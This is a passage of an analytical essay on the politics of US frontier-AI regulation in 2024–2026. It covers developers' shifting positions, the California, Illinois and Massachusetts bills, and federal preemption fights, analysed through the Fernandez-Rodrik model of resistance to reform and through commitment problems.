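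Anthropic's practice is less consistent than its proposals. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A company can support compulsory tests and still refuse a voluntary one, because a voluntary test delays only that company. Still, the refusal suggests that companies do not always act on their convictions when a test is optional.

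Google's existing practice and commercial interests both give it reason to support the new regulator. It already publishes a safety framework, so an audit against that framework would change little. Confidential reports would protect its secrets and its reputation. It also wants other governments to accept models that the regulator has verified, which would be especially useful to a company that sells almost everywhere. Google may still be sincere. The paper's argument that an industry-funded body could pay enough to recruit experts is strong, given how few of them work for government.

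Microsoft's 2023 blueprint called for licensing both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Microsoft sells computing from such data centres, so a licence that smaller competitors struggled to get could have brought it customers. This position best fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs, but it is also the oldest. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Microsoft agreed to voluntary government testing, a far smaller commitment than a licence.

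Commercial interest best explains Meta's position. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models and cannot recall them, so a regulator would have good reason to examine those models for longer. TechCentral.ie notes that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. In an August essay, described in PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed instead that developers share partly trained models with the government, so that officials could find and fix security weaknesses without delaying the release. That could be useful, especially for cyber defence, but tests on a partly trained model can miss abilities that it acquires later.

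Zuckerberg also argues on principle that the greatest danger from AI is one organisation gaining too much control, and that open models spread control more widely. He argues that the United States could lose its lead through even a month's delay. This concern about delay applies more strongly to open models than to closed ones, because Chinese developers would keep releasing open models while American reviewers worked. As a safeguard, he proposes a board at Meta that would approve the company's release criteria and check releases against them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

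Meta has since accepted an outside auditor by signing the voluntary White House accord, as have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Zuckerberg mainly objects to delaying releases, and an auditor can monitor safety without delaying them.

### How OpenAI changed its position

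OpenAI has gone further than the other companies both in supporting mandatory oversight and in opposing it. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. The company opposed California's SB 1047 the following year. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with developers and for relief from state laws. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

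By June 2026 OpenAI again wanted compulsory rules, including government testing and yearly outside audits. It had supported compulsory audits for almost four months by the time of the White House accord in late September. But it has not returned to its 2023 position, because the licensing agency Altman described then could have refused licences, while the testers in the 2026 proposal can only make recommendations.

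A change in beliefs could explain part of this. OpenAI's June proposal cites early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which would be a good reason to want more oversight in 2026 than in 2025. A change in beliefs is a weaker explanation for why licensing would be sensible in 2023 and disastrous two years later. Two years without a catastrophe had reassured some people, but the models had also become much more capable.

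Commercial interest explains the retreat more easily. In early 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licence requirement would have hindered companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it had strong competitors at home and in China, and it could have lost customers to them during a delay. Commercial interest also explains some of the 2026 proposal. The Decoder points out that compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. One such measure in OpenAI's proposal would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. But a security official with no stake in OpenAI might well want the same restriction.

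Existing law, however, is the best predictor of the details. OpenAI's list of basic duties closely follows what California, New York and Illinois had already approved, including the yearly audits in the Illinois bill. Because the company would have to meet those duties anyway, a federal law with the same content would add little cost, and OpenAI wanted that law to override state rules on the same risks. By 2026 the company was choosing between one set of rules and several, whereas in 2023 having no regulation had still been an option.

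### Risk assessments every four months in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts dispute tested how far OpenAI's support for state rules went. On July 23, 2026, State Senator Rush proposed an amendment to a large economic development bill. The amendment, printed in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to publish a risk report every 180 days, undergo a yearly audit, and hire outside evaluators to assess each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and would publish their own reports, stating where they disagreed with the company.

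Parts of the amendment match Anthropic's framework from the month before almost word for word. Both would have evaluators judge the "appropriateness and materiality of any redactions" and call for funding for "nascent organizations seeking to become" evaluators. The senator's staff may have borrowed from the framework, which was public, or both texts may have a common source. Anthropic also writes legislation, as a leaked draft bill shows. In any case, the overlap is much better evidence of influence than a donation would be.

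The amendment also goes beyond the framework, which sets no interval for outside evaluations. Because evaluations would come more often than risk reports, evaluators would sometimes review the same report twice. Anthropic supported the requirement anyway, as did safety groups, while OpenAI and Google opposed it (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). As in Yandle's story, a principled group and a company with something to gain were on the same side.

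The cost of the evaluations is unlikely to explain the opposition. Even at $10 million each, three a year would cost a company 0.15% of its revenue if it took in $20 billion. Publicity and precedent probably mattered more. An outsider would regularly tell the public whether the company was understating its risks, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* noted that the proposal could set a new standard for AI regulation.

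OpenAI had given its general reasons eight days before the amendment. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, urged states to copy the common elements of the three existing laws, warned against "policy creep", and praised Illinois for adding audits that California lacked. It isn't obvious, then, why Massachusetts could not improve on Illinois in turn. His best answer is that an Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, whereas a Massachusetts evaluator would assess the models themselves. He argues that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts, who can use classified information.

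Google's June paper suggests a different objection. Google wants auditors to judge the substance of a company's safety work only after a standards body has agreed what good work looks like. The Massachusetts evaluations could begin in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to develop the plan for evaluators' standards. Companies could therefore face public verdicts before anyone had defined the evaluators' qualifications. The developer would also normally choose and pay its evaluator, although payment could not depend on the result. Anthropic's framework suggests random assignment to stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, but the amendment does not include this.

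The state Senate passed the $575 million package, with AI rules attached, just after midnight on July 24 and sent it into negotiations with the House (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The four-monthly requirement seems to have survived that vote, since The Information still described it as a Senate proposal in September. New legislative rules allow such negotiations to continue after the old July 31 deadline (Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). Neither side had won by September 16, when Massachusetts still had no broad AI regulation in force (WAMC's *Mass. officials, pollster weigh how AI regulations will shape midterms*, 2026).

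### The Illinois liability bill

Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it.

This case separates the possible motives better than the other cases do. Suppose each developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost it $100 billion in damages. The bill would then be worth up to $100 million a year to each developer. Anthropic would have benefited like the others, and it could have qualified at little extra cost because it already published safety reports. We would therefore expect Anthropic to support the bill, whether it was guided by immediate profit or by its existing practice.

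Anthropic's opposition is more consistent with conviction than with commercial interest. In its June framework, the company takes the same view of federal law, arguing that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons. If it believes its models are safer than its rivals', it will expect liability to cost those rivals more, and it may want customers to see it as the careful company. But both benefits are uncertain, and a company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted protection from lawsuits.

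In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, a frontier safety law, rather than SB 3444, the liability bill. OpenAI had backed SB 3444, but two months later, in a June proposal, it rejected "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm. The company could argue that these positions are consistent because SB 3444's protection came with conditions. But a developer could have met the reporting condition by publishing documents that no outsider had checked.

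## Uncertainty about who will lose

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can be fairly sure that any law on frontier AI will apply to them, but a start-up that might train a large model in five years cannot tell whether it will be covered. Many opponents of California's SB 1047 in 2024 were in that position. The bill did not apply to them, and most would probably never have crossed its thresholds. An economic model from 1991 describes how people facing this uncertainty can block a reform that most of them would have liked.

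### Voting no to a likely improvement

In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Fernandez and Rodrik ask why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed opening the economy to foreign competition, but became the policy's staunchest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. They argue that nobody could tell beforehand which firms would do well.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform, and 49 of them know that they will gain 5 each. Of the other 51, two will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1, but nobody knows which two. Each of the 51 therefore expects

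(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76

and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49, even though 51 people would have gained and the total would have risen by 51 × 5 − 49 = 206. If the two lucky voters had known who they were, they would have switched sides and the reform would have passed.

These 51 voters can know that the total will rise and still have a good reason to vote no, unlike opponents who think a testing law would do more harm than good.

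In the full model, the uncertainty comes from the cost of changing jobs. When a tariff falls, workers in the protected industry can move to the exporting one. Moving is harder for some than for others, and workers learn how hard it is for them only after paying to retrain. A start-up considering whether to train its own large model is in a roughly similar position, because it has to spend a lot of money before it learns whether it can compete.

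### Why the status quo has an advantage

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In the second column below, the uncertain voters expect a small gain on average, so everyone votes yes. Afterwards, 70 of them learn that they lost.

| | Reform that fails | Reform that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who know they will gain 5 | 49 | 10 |
| Uncertain voters who will gain 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Uncertain voters who will lose 1 | 49 | 70 |
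| What each uncertain voter expects | −0.76 | +0.33 |
| First vote | 49 to 51 | 100 to 0 |
| Vote if everyone knew their own result | 51 to 49 | 30 to 70 |
| Change in the total | +206 | +80 |

The 70 losers can repeal the second reform at the next vote. Voters who mistakenly rejected the first reform never find out who would have gained from it, so they reject it again. Unpopular reforms therefore tend to be repealed, while reforms that would have become popular never start. Both reforms raise the total, so keeping the status quo leaves society worse off in either case.

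The prospect that a reform will be repealed can increase opposition to it. A worker who expects a tariff to come back after the next vote may decide that retraining isn't worth the money, and so vote against removing the tariff. But people who have moved into the industries that benefit will vote to keep the reform, which makes repeal less likely.

The argument also assumes that repeal is fairly easy. Many critics of AI regulation expect a new agency to defend its own existence. If they are right, a bad reform could last as long as a bad status quo. The advantage of the status quo would then be smaller than in the model, although voters would have more reason to be careful before adopting a reform.

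### The difference from risk aversion

Fernandez and Rodrik assume that voters care only about the average result, which for the 51 voters is a loss. These voters' opposition therefore does not come from risk aversion, which leads people to turn down some gambles that are good on average because the possible loss bothers them more than the possible gain attracts them.

Insurance would solve only one of the two problems. Suppose an insurer offered to replace each uncertain voter's gamble with its average result. A risk-averse voter facing an average gain would accept and vote yes. The 51 voters would each face a certain loss of 0.76, so they would still vote no.

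Better information or compensation would help them. The 49 known winners could pay each of the other 51 voters 0.80, which would cost them about 0.83 each out of a gain of 5. But after the reform there would be 51 winners, a majority that could vote to stop the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that this may make such deals hard to reach.

### Whom SB 1047 covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in 2024. The bill defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that many operations.

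Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have had to hire an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

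Under the bill, people who fine-tuned someone else's model, meaning they adapted it by training it further, took over responsibility for it only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The version that passed in August also required this computing to be worth more than $10 million, according to Inside Global Tech. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable precautions.

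From 2027 a state agency could have changed both of SB 1047's thresholds for computing operations, but not the $100 million minimum. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* emphasised that changing the minimum would have taken another law. This would have protected small developers more than many of them seemed to realise. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $25 million by 2028, and the bill would not apply to it. Even if the agency had cut the operation threshold to a hundredth of its original level, a university laboratory would still have had to spend more than $100 million on one model before the bill applied.

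### What opponents outside the thresholds feared

This hypothetical example applies the Fernandez and Rodrik model to start-ups. Suppose each of 100 start-ups would gain $300,000 from a safety law because customers would trust AI more. Five of them will eventually grow large enough for the law to apply, at a cost of $20 million each, but nobody knows which five. Each start-up's expected cost is $1 million, which exceeds its gain, so all 100 oppose the law even though 95 of them would benefit from it.

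Several groups objected to SB 1047 on grounds like these: Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers; NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association; Engine (2024), which represents start-ups; Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all support openly released software or models and wrote a joint letter; and the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), which signed a letter with other policy groups.

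| Opponent | Small developers could cross the thresholds later | Liability for what others do with a model | Agency's power to move the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVCA | No | Yes | No |
| International Center for Law & Economics | No | Yes | No |

Some arguments about future coverage were weak. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, which doesn't show that they spent it on training a single model. It also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the three had used that much in their original training.

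Engine argued more convincingly that start-ups could not plan around the thresholds, because regulators could raise them as the technology advanced or lower them as developers learned to do more with less computing power. By contrast, other opponents, Mozilla and its co-signers, expected start-ups and academics to pass the operation count soon and wanted the law to require the agency to update its criteria regularly.

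The concern about openly released models was more substantial. Under SB 1047, a company that published a model's weights would have stayed partly responsible for copies that other people modified. The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It noted that 50 to 100 training examples can start to change a model's behaviour, but responsibility would pass to the person making the changes only after they had used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training.

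If large companies had stopped publishing models in response to California's SB 1047, many small companies would have lost the models they build on, as the AI Alliance warned in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Cole Roberts, the head of a healthcare start-up, said in a comment in *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto with 228 signatures, that his company could not do its work without open models. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would "cripple" academic AI research, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Academics were divided, though, and the signatories of *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, who also worked with open models, backed the bill.

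This fear involves a different uncertainty from the one in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, where voters know a reform's total effect and are unsure only about their own share. People who used Meta's models were unsure how much the bill would hurt them as a group. If Meta had stopped publishing its models, nearly all of them would have lost at once, whatever their size or prospects.

Other opponents had nothing to do with frontier models, including associations of fuel retailers and land-title companies that were registered against the bill in June 2024. NVCA's letter of August 6 quoted a rule about "hazardous capability" that the committee had proposed replacing in June. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, opponents argued that the science of testing was too undeveloped to support such a law, which is a belief about whether the law could work. Some small AI companies,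 such as Elicit, supported the bill.

The model is also hard to test with letters from investors and associations, because each of them speaks for many companies at once. In the invented example, the 100 start-ups together gain $30 million and lose $100 million. An investor who owned shares in all of them would oppose the law even if they knew which five would end up paying. Uncertainty about individual results matters when each company decides for itself, so statements from individual founders are better evidence. The founders who commented on the petition wrote much more about open models and innovation in general than about crossing a threshold.

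### A veto by one person

The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the final version by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so if uncertainty among start-ups helped defeat it, that uncertainty must have influenced him.

His veto message gives little sign of that. It does not mention the possibility that the bill would later apply to small companies. Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted the rules to depend on how people use a model and to rest on better evidence. Taken literally, his first objection is a reason to regulate more developers, which would have given start-ups more to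 worry about.

Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and business groups had lobbied him heavily. He may well have cared about their objections without repeating them in the message, but the public record doesn't establish that he did.

### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models. Li, who had criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener used some of the recommendations in a new bill, SB 53.

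SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. In July, a committee added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators raised it to $500 million by September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, dropped outside audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

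| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| Who could change the operation count | A state agency, from 2027 | Only the legislature, on a department's advice |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with published risk assessments |
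| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Developers below the revenue limit still had some duties, including a short report on each new model, but the law gave them little reason to fear a regulator's later decisions. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final one that September.

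The opposition also shrank. In June 2024, 21 organisations opposed SB 1047 outright or unless legislators amended it. By September 2025, nine took one of those positions on SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, moved from outright to conditional opposition. Anthropic and the University of California, which were on neither of the 2024 lists, registered support. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed.

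These lists are a rough guide, because they come from different stages of the two bills and some groups had not updated their positions after the last amendments. The 2025 lists also leave out some of the most relevant organisations: Andreessen Horowitz, Engine, Mozilla and Hugging Face. These organisations may have been satisfied with SB 53, or they may simply not have registered a position.

### Less uncertainty or lower costs

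In the invented example, each start-up faced a 5% chance of a $20 million cost and would gain $300,000. Legislators could cut the expected cost from $1 million to $200,000 by reducing the chance to 1%, or to $100,000 by reducing the cost to $2 million. Either change would be enough to win each start-up's support. SB 53 made both kinds of change at once, so we can't tell from start-ups' silence in 2025 which one mattered.

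The reactions of large developers are more informative, because these firms knew both bills would apply to them. Anthropic, whose existing practices already matched much of SB 53, contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group complained about fines, trade secrets and reporting deadlines. They also complained that SB 53 left out small developers whose models might be dangerous, the opposite of what start-ups had feared in 2024. For these groups, lower costs explain the change better than greater certainty about who would have to comply.

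Developers' costs had also become more predictable. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to judge whether a court would later consider a risk unreasonable, while under SB 53 it mainly has to publish documents and follow them. This reduced uncertainty about how much a known loser would lose, which is a different problem from not knowing who the losers are.

By then, Newsom also had a report he had commissioned, and AI had become more capable over the year, so he and others may have changed their minds about the risk. In the model, voters can only accept or reject a fixed reform, and they learn nothing after rejecting it. In California they learned from other sources and then voted on a different bill. Nobody found out how many start-ups SB 1047 would eventually have covered.

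The two cases differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart. Illinois's 2026 law provides a little more evidence, because it added yearly audits to much the same template and still passed. This suggests legislators can ask for more when it is clear who will have to comply. But by then two other states had similar laws and public concern had grown, which may also explain why it passed.

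The FRONTIER Act may provide a better test, because officials could not extend it to small companies by lowering its thresholds. If companies far below the thresholds still oppose the bill, their main reason is probably not fear that the thresholds will be lowered.

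## Promises that cannot be enforced and the dispute over state laws

The winners in the first voting example could promise to compensate the losers, but after the reform they could vote to stop paying. Economists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would help both sides fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. A similar problem now complicates the dispute in Congress over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Safety advocates would have to give up state rules now in return for federal ones that a later government might not keep.

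### Why nobody can bind the next legislature

Acemoglu objected to the political Coase theorem because nobody can enforce the state's own promises. If a private buyer refuses to pay, the seller can go to court and the state will enforce the contract, but no such remedy exists when the state breaks a promise. A ruler who keeps power therefore cannot credibly promise not to use it, while one who gives up power in return for a pension can no longer make the citizens pay it.

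Congress can require yearly audits with no end date, but a later Congress can repeal the requirement. A government that dislikes the audits may not need to repeal them. It can cut the regulator's funding, appoint an official who doesn't believe in the rules, or never finish the regulations the audits depend on. American courts will make the government honour many ordinary contracts, such as a purchase of equipment, but they generally won't stop Congress from changing how it regulates an industry.

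Repeated dealings can partly replace enforcement. In Acemoglu's model, a ruler may keep a promise because citizens would otherwise stop working in the open economy. Repeated dealings are less reliable in Congress, where the members who break a bargain may not be the ones who made it. Acemoglu also finds that a deal without outside enforcement may have to hold output below its maximum, because a larger output is more tempting to seize. By analogy, mild duties on AI firms may outlast strict ones, since an industry-friendly government would gain less by scrapping them. Arms control treaties also lack an outside enforcer, because there is no world government.

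### A deal that both sides want and refuse

Suppose safety advocates value state laws, including those they expect states to pass, at 12. Congress offers them federal duties worth 20 in return for a ban on those state laws. With probability p, a later government guts the duties while the ban stays, which leaves the advocates with nothing. They accept only if

20 × (1 − p) ≥ 12, so p can be at most 0.4.

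Developers have the mirror-image fear. Suppose state laws cost them 10 and the federal duties would cost them 6. With probability q, a later Congress tightens the duties until they cost 16. Developers accept only if

6 × (1 − q) + 16 × q ≤ 10, so q can also be at most 0.4.

If the deal were certain to last, advocates would gain 8 and developers would save 4. But if each side thought it had a 50% chance of lasting, both would refuse.

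The example leaves out the chance that later changes could benefit either side. Developers would save money if a later government greatly weakened the duties, and advocates would gain if it tightened them. Counting these possible gains makes each side more willing to accept the deal. The deal is therefore most likely to fail when each side expects the other to be stronger later, or when both dislike risk.

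Advocates could also ask for more. If p is 0.5, duties worth 24 would make up for the risk, but if p is 0.8, they would have to be worth 60. Moderate distrust increases what advocates need from a deal, and severe distrust can increase it beyond anything Congress could realistically offer.

### Six attempts to override state laws

| Proposal | What it offered on frontier safety | What it would do to state laws |
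|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Essentially nothing | Block most AI-specific laws for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing binding | Challenge them in court and withhold some federal money |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Existing regulators and industry-led standards | Override those that impose "undue burdens" |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and twice-yearly audits, all for three years | Override laws on developing AI models for three years |
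| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties in tiers, plus emergency orders | Override rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Wider reporting, and duties on AI that helps build its successors | Override only weaker laws |

Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed the 2025 moratorium as part of a budget bill. States that enforced their own AI rules would have lost federal funding (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium. Anthropic had been lobbying against it, according to Albergotti (*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, 2025). Nobody had offered the opponents anything that a later government could take away, so this was not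 a commitment problem. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order can still discourage states without overriding their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

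The administration also put direct pressure on Utah, a Republican state. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling a frontier safety bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither case proves that the pressure was decisive. Colorado's law had local critics too, and many state bills fail without federal pressure.

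The March 2026 framework offered something in return, but little that safety advocates wanted. It proposed protections for children, for consumers facing higher energy bills, and for people whose voice or likeness AI might copy (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Butler's group called it light on protection. Republicans planned to attach preemption to children's online safety bills, hoping to win Democratic votes (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

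### The June draft and its three-year limit

The Great American AI Act was the first of these proposals to include binding duties on frontier developers. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Lori Trahan's office, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which at the time received $15 million. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This directly addresses the fear that Washington would stop enforcing the rules. The office also defended the three-year limit on preemption as a way to make Congress return to the subject.

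The transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. If Congress had then done nothing, states would have regained their powers and developers would no longer have had these federal duties.

Two software trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, criticised its preemption of state laws. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The AFL-CIO's president opposed any attempt to restrict what states can do (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk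 but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax).

A group of 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption clause. They expected the industry to use it to get other state measures struck down in court. The sponsors had said that states could still regulate how people use AI, but that assurance would not bind a judge.

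In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI risk, gives the most careful version of this objection. He considers the draft bill's safety duties the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he thinks the bill would have done more harm than good because it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase. He expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, so a state rule about chatbots for children might be overridden if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its model.

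His larger worry is about state laws that don't exist yet. He expects that, as risks become harder to deny, states will pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. He also doubts that the Commerce Department would make enforcement a priority, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. In terms of the example, the advocates would be giving up more than the present laws are worth, and p might be high from the first day.

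Bullock would still like a narrower version to pass. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define them. A federal regulator could write detailed rules and revoke the licence of a lenient auditor. If he is right, refusing every deal would also mean losing the chance of such oversight.

### From the FRONTIER Act to a federal floor

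The July bill narrowed preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. According to the section-by-section summary from Lori Trahan's office, the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preserves state rules that protect minors. The changes satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft. Trahan's office says the group now supports the bill.

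Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objected. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would start immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. The preemption clause had also lost its three-year limit. States would therefore give up their powers permanently before anyone knew whether the federal replacement worked. Of the published objections, this one comes closest to the commitment problem.

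On November 19, Trahan released an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override less protective state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte has not endorsed it. A floor offers little to an industry that wants a single set of national rules, because California could still set stricter rules than Congress.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws with a single federal rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimated savings depend on the association's own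 assumptions.

The number of state bills is a poor guide to how frontier developers in particular are affected. The three existing state frontier laws are so similar that complying with all of them should cost only somewhat more than complying with one. The industry has more to fear from what states might do next, such as the Massachusetts proposal for assessments every four months, so both sides are arguing largely about laws that no state has passed.

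### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared privately with congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its main terms. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, such as one that kills more than 50 people. To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

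Safety advocates reacted angrily, and Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects many of their comments. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law. It appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, while the federal government would have to meet a very high bar to do so. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, quoted Anthropic's own June framework, which opposed preemption unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He argued that, by that standard, the draft should not have overridden any state law.

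Bullock's criticism was milder. He found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its rulemaking and emergency powers, but better on auditors' access to information. He was surprised that it did not require the government to license auditors, since unlicensed auditors would compete to be the least troublesome. He thought the emergency powers may be weak because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones.

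Anthropic had recently experienced this when the Commerce Department's June order about foreign users forced it to withdraw two models. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a repeat, just as keeping state laws would protect the public from a lax federal regulator. The draft required a judge's approval but removed much of the protection that state laws gave the public, which probably explains some of the anger.

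Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on October 18 in comments that Zvi quotes at length. Cimino said the company would revise the preemption language to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended court review because the power to halt a model is substantial, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses that power. He said it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's use inside the company, and said Anthropic was still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

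He justified including preemption by saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that limits neither state nor federal regulation. That is plausible, but Zvi objected to the timing. Democrats looked likely to win at least the House in November, so he saw no reason to accept a compromise in the last weeks of a Republican Congress.

His objection makes sense if the two sides face a commitment problem. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep a deal it made while weak. Its opponents therefore want to lock in as much as possible before then, while the side growing stronger would rather wait. But waiting also makes sense for anyone who expects a better offer later.

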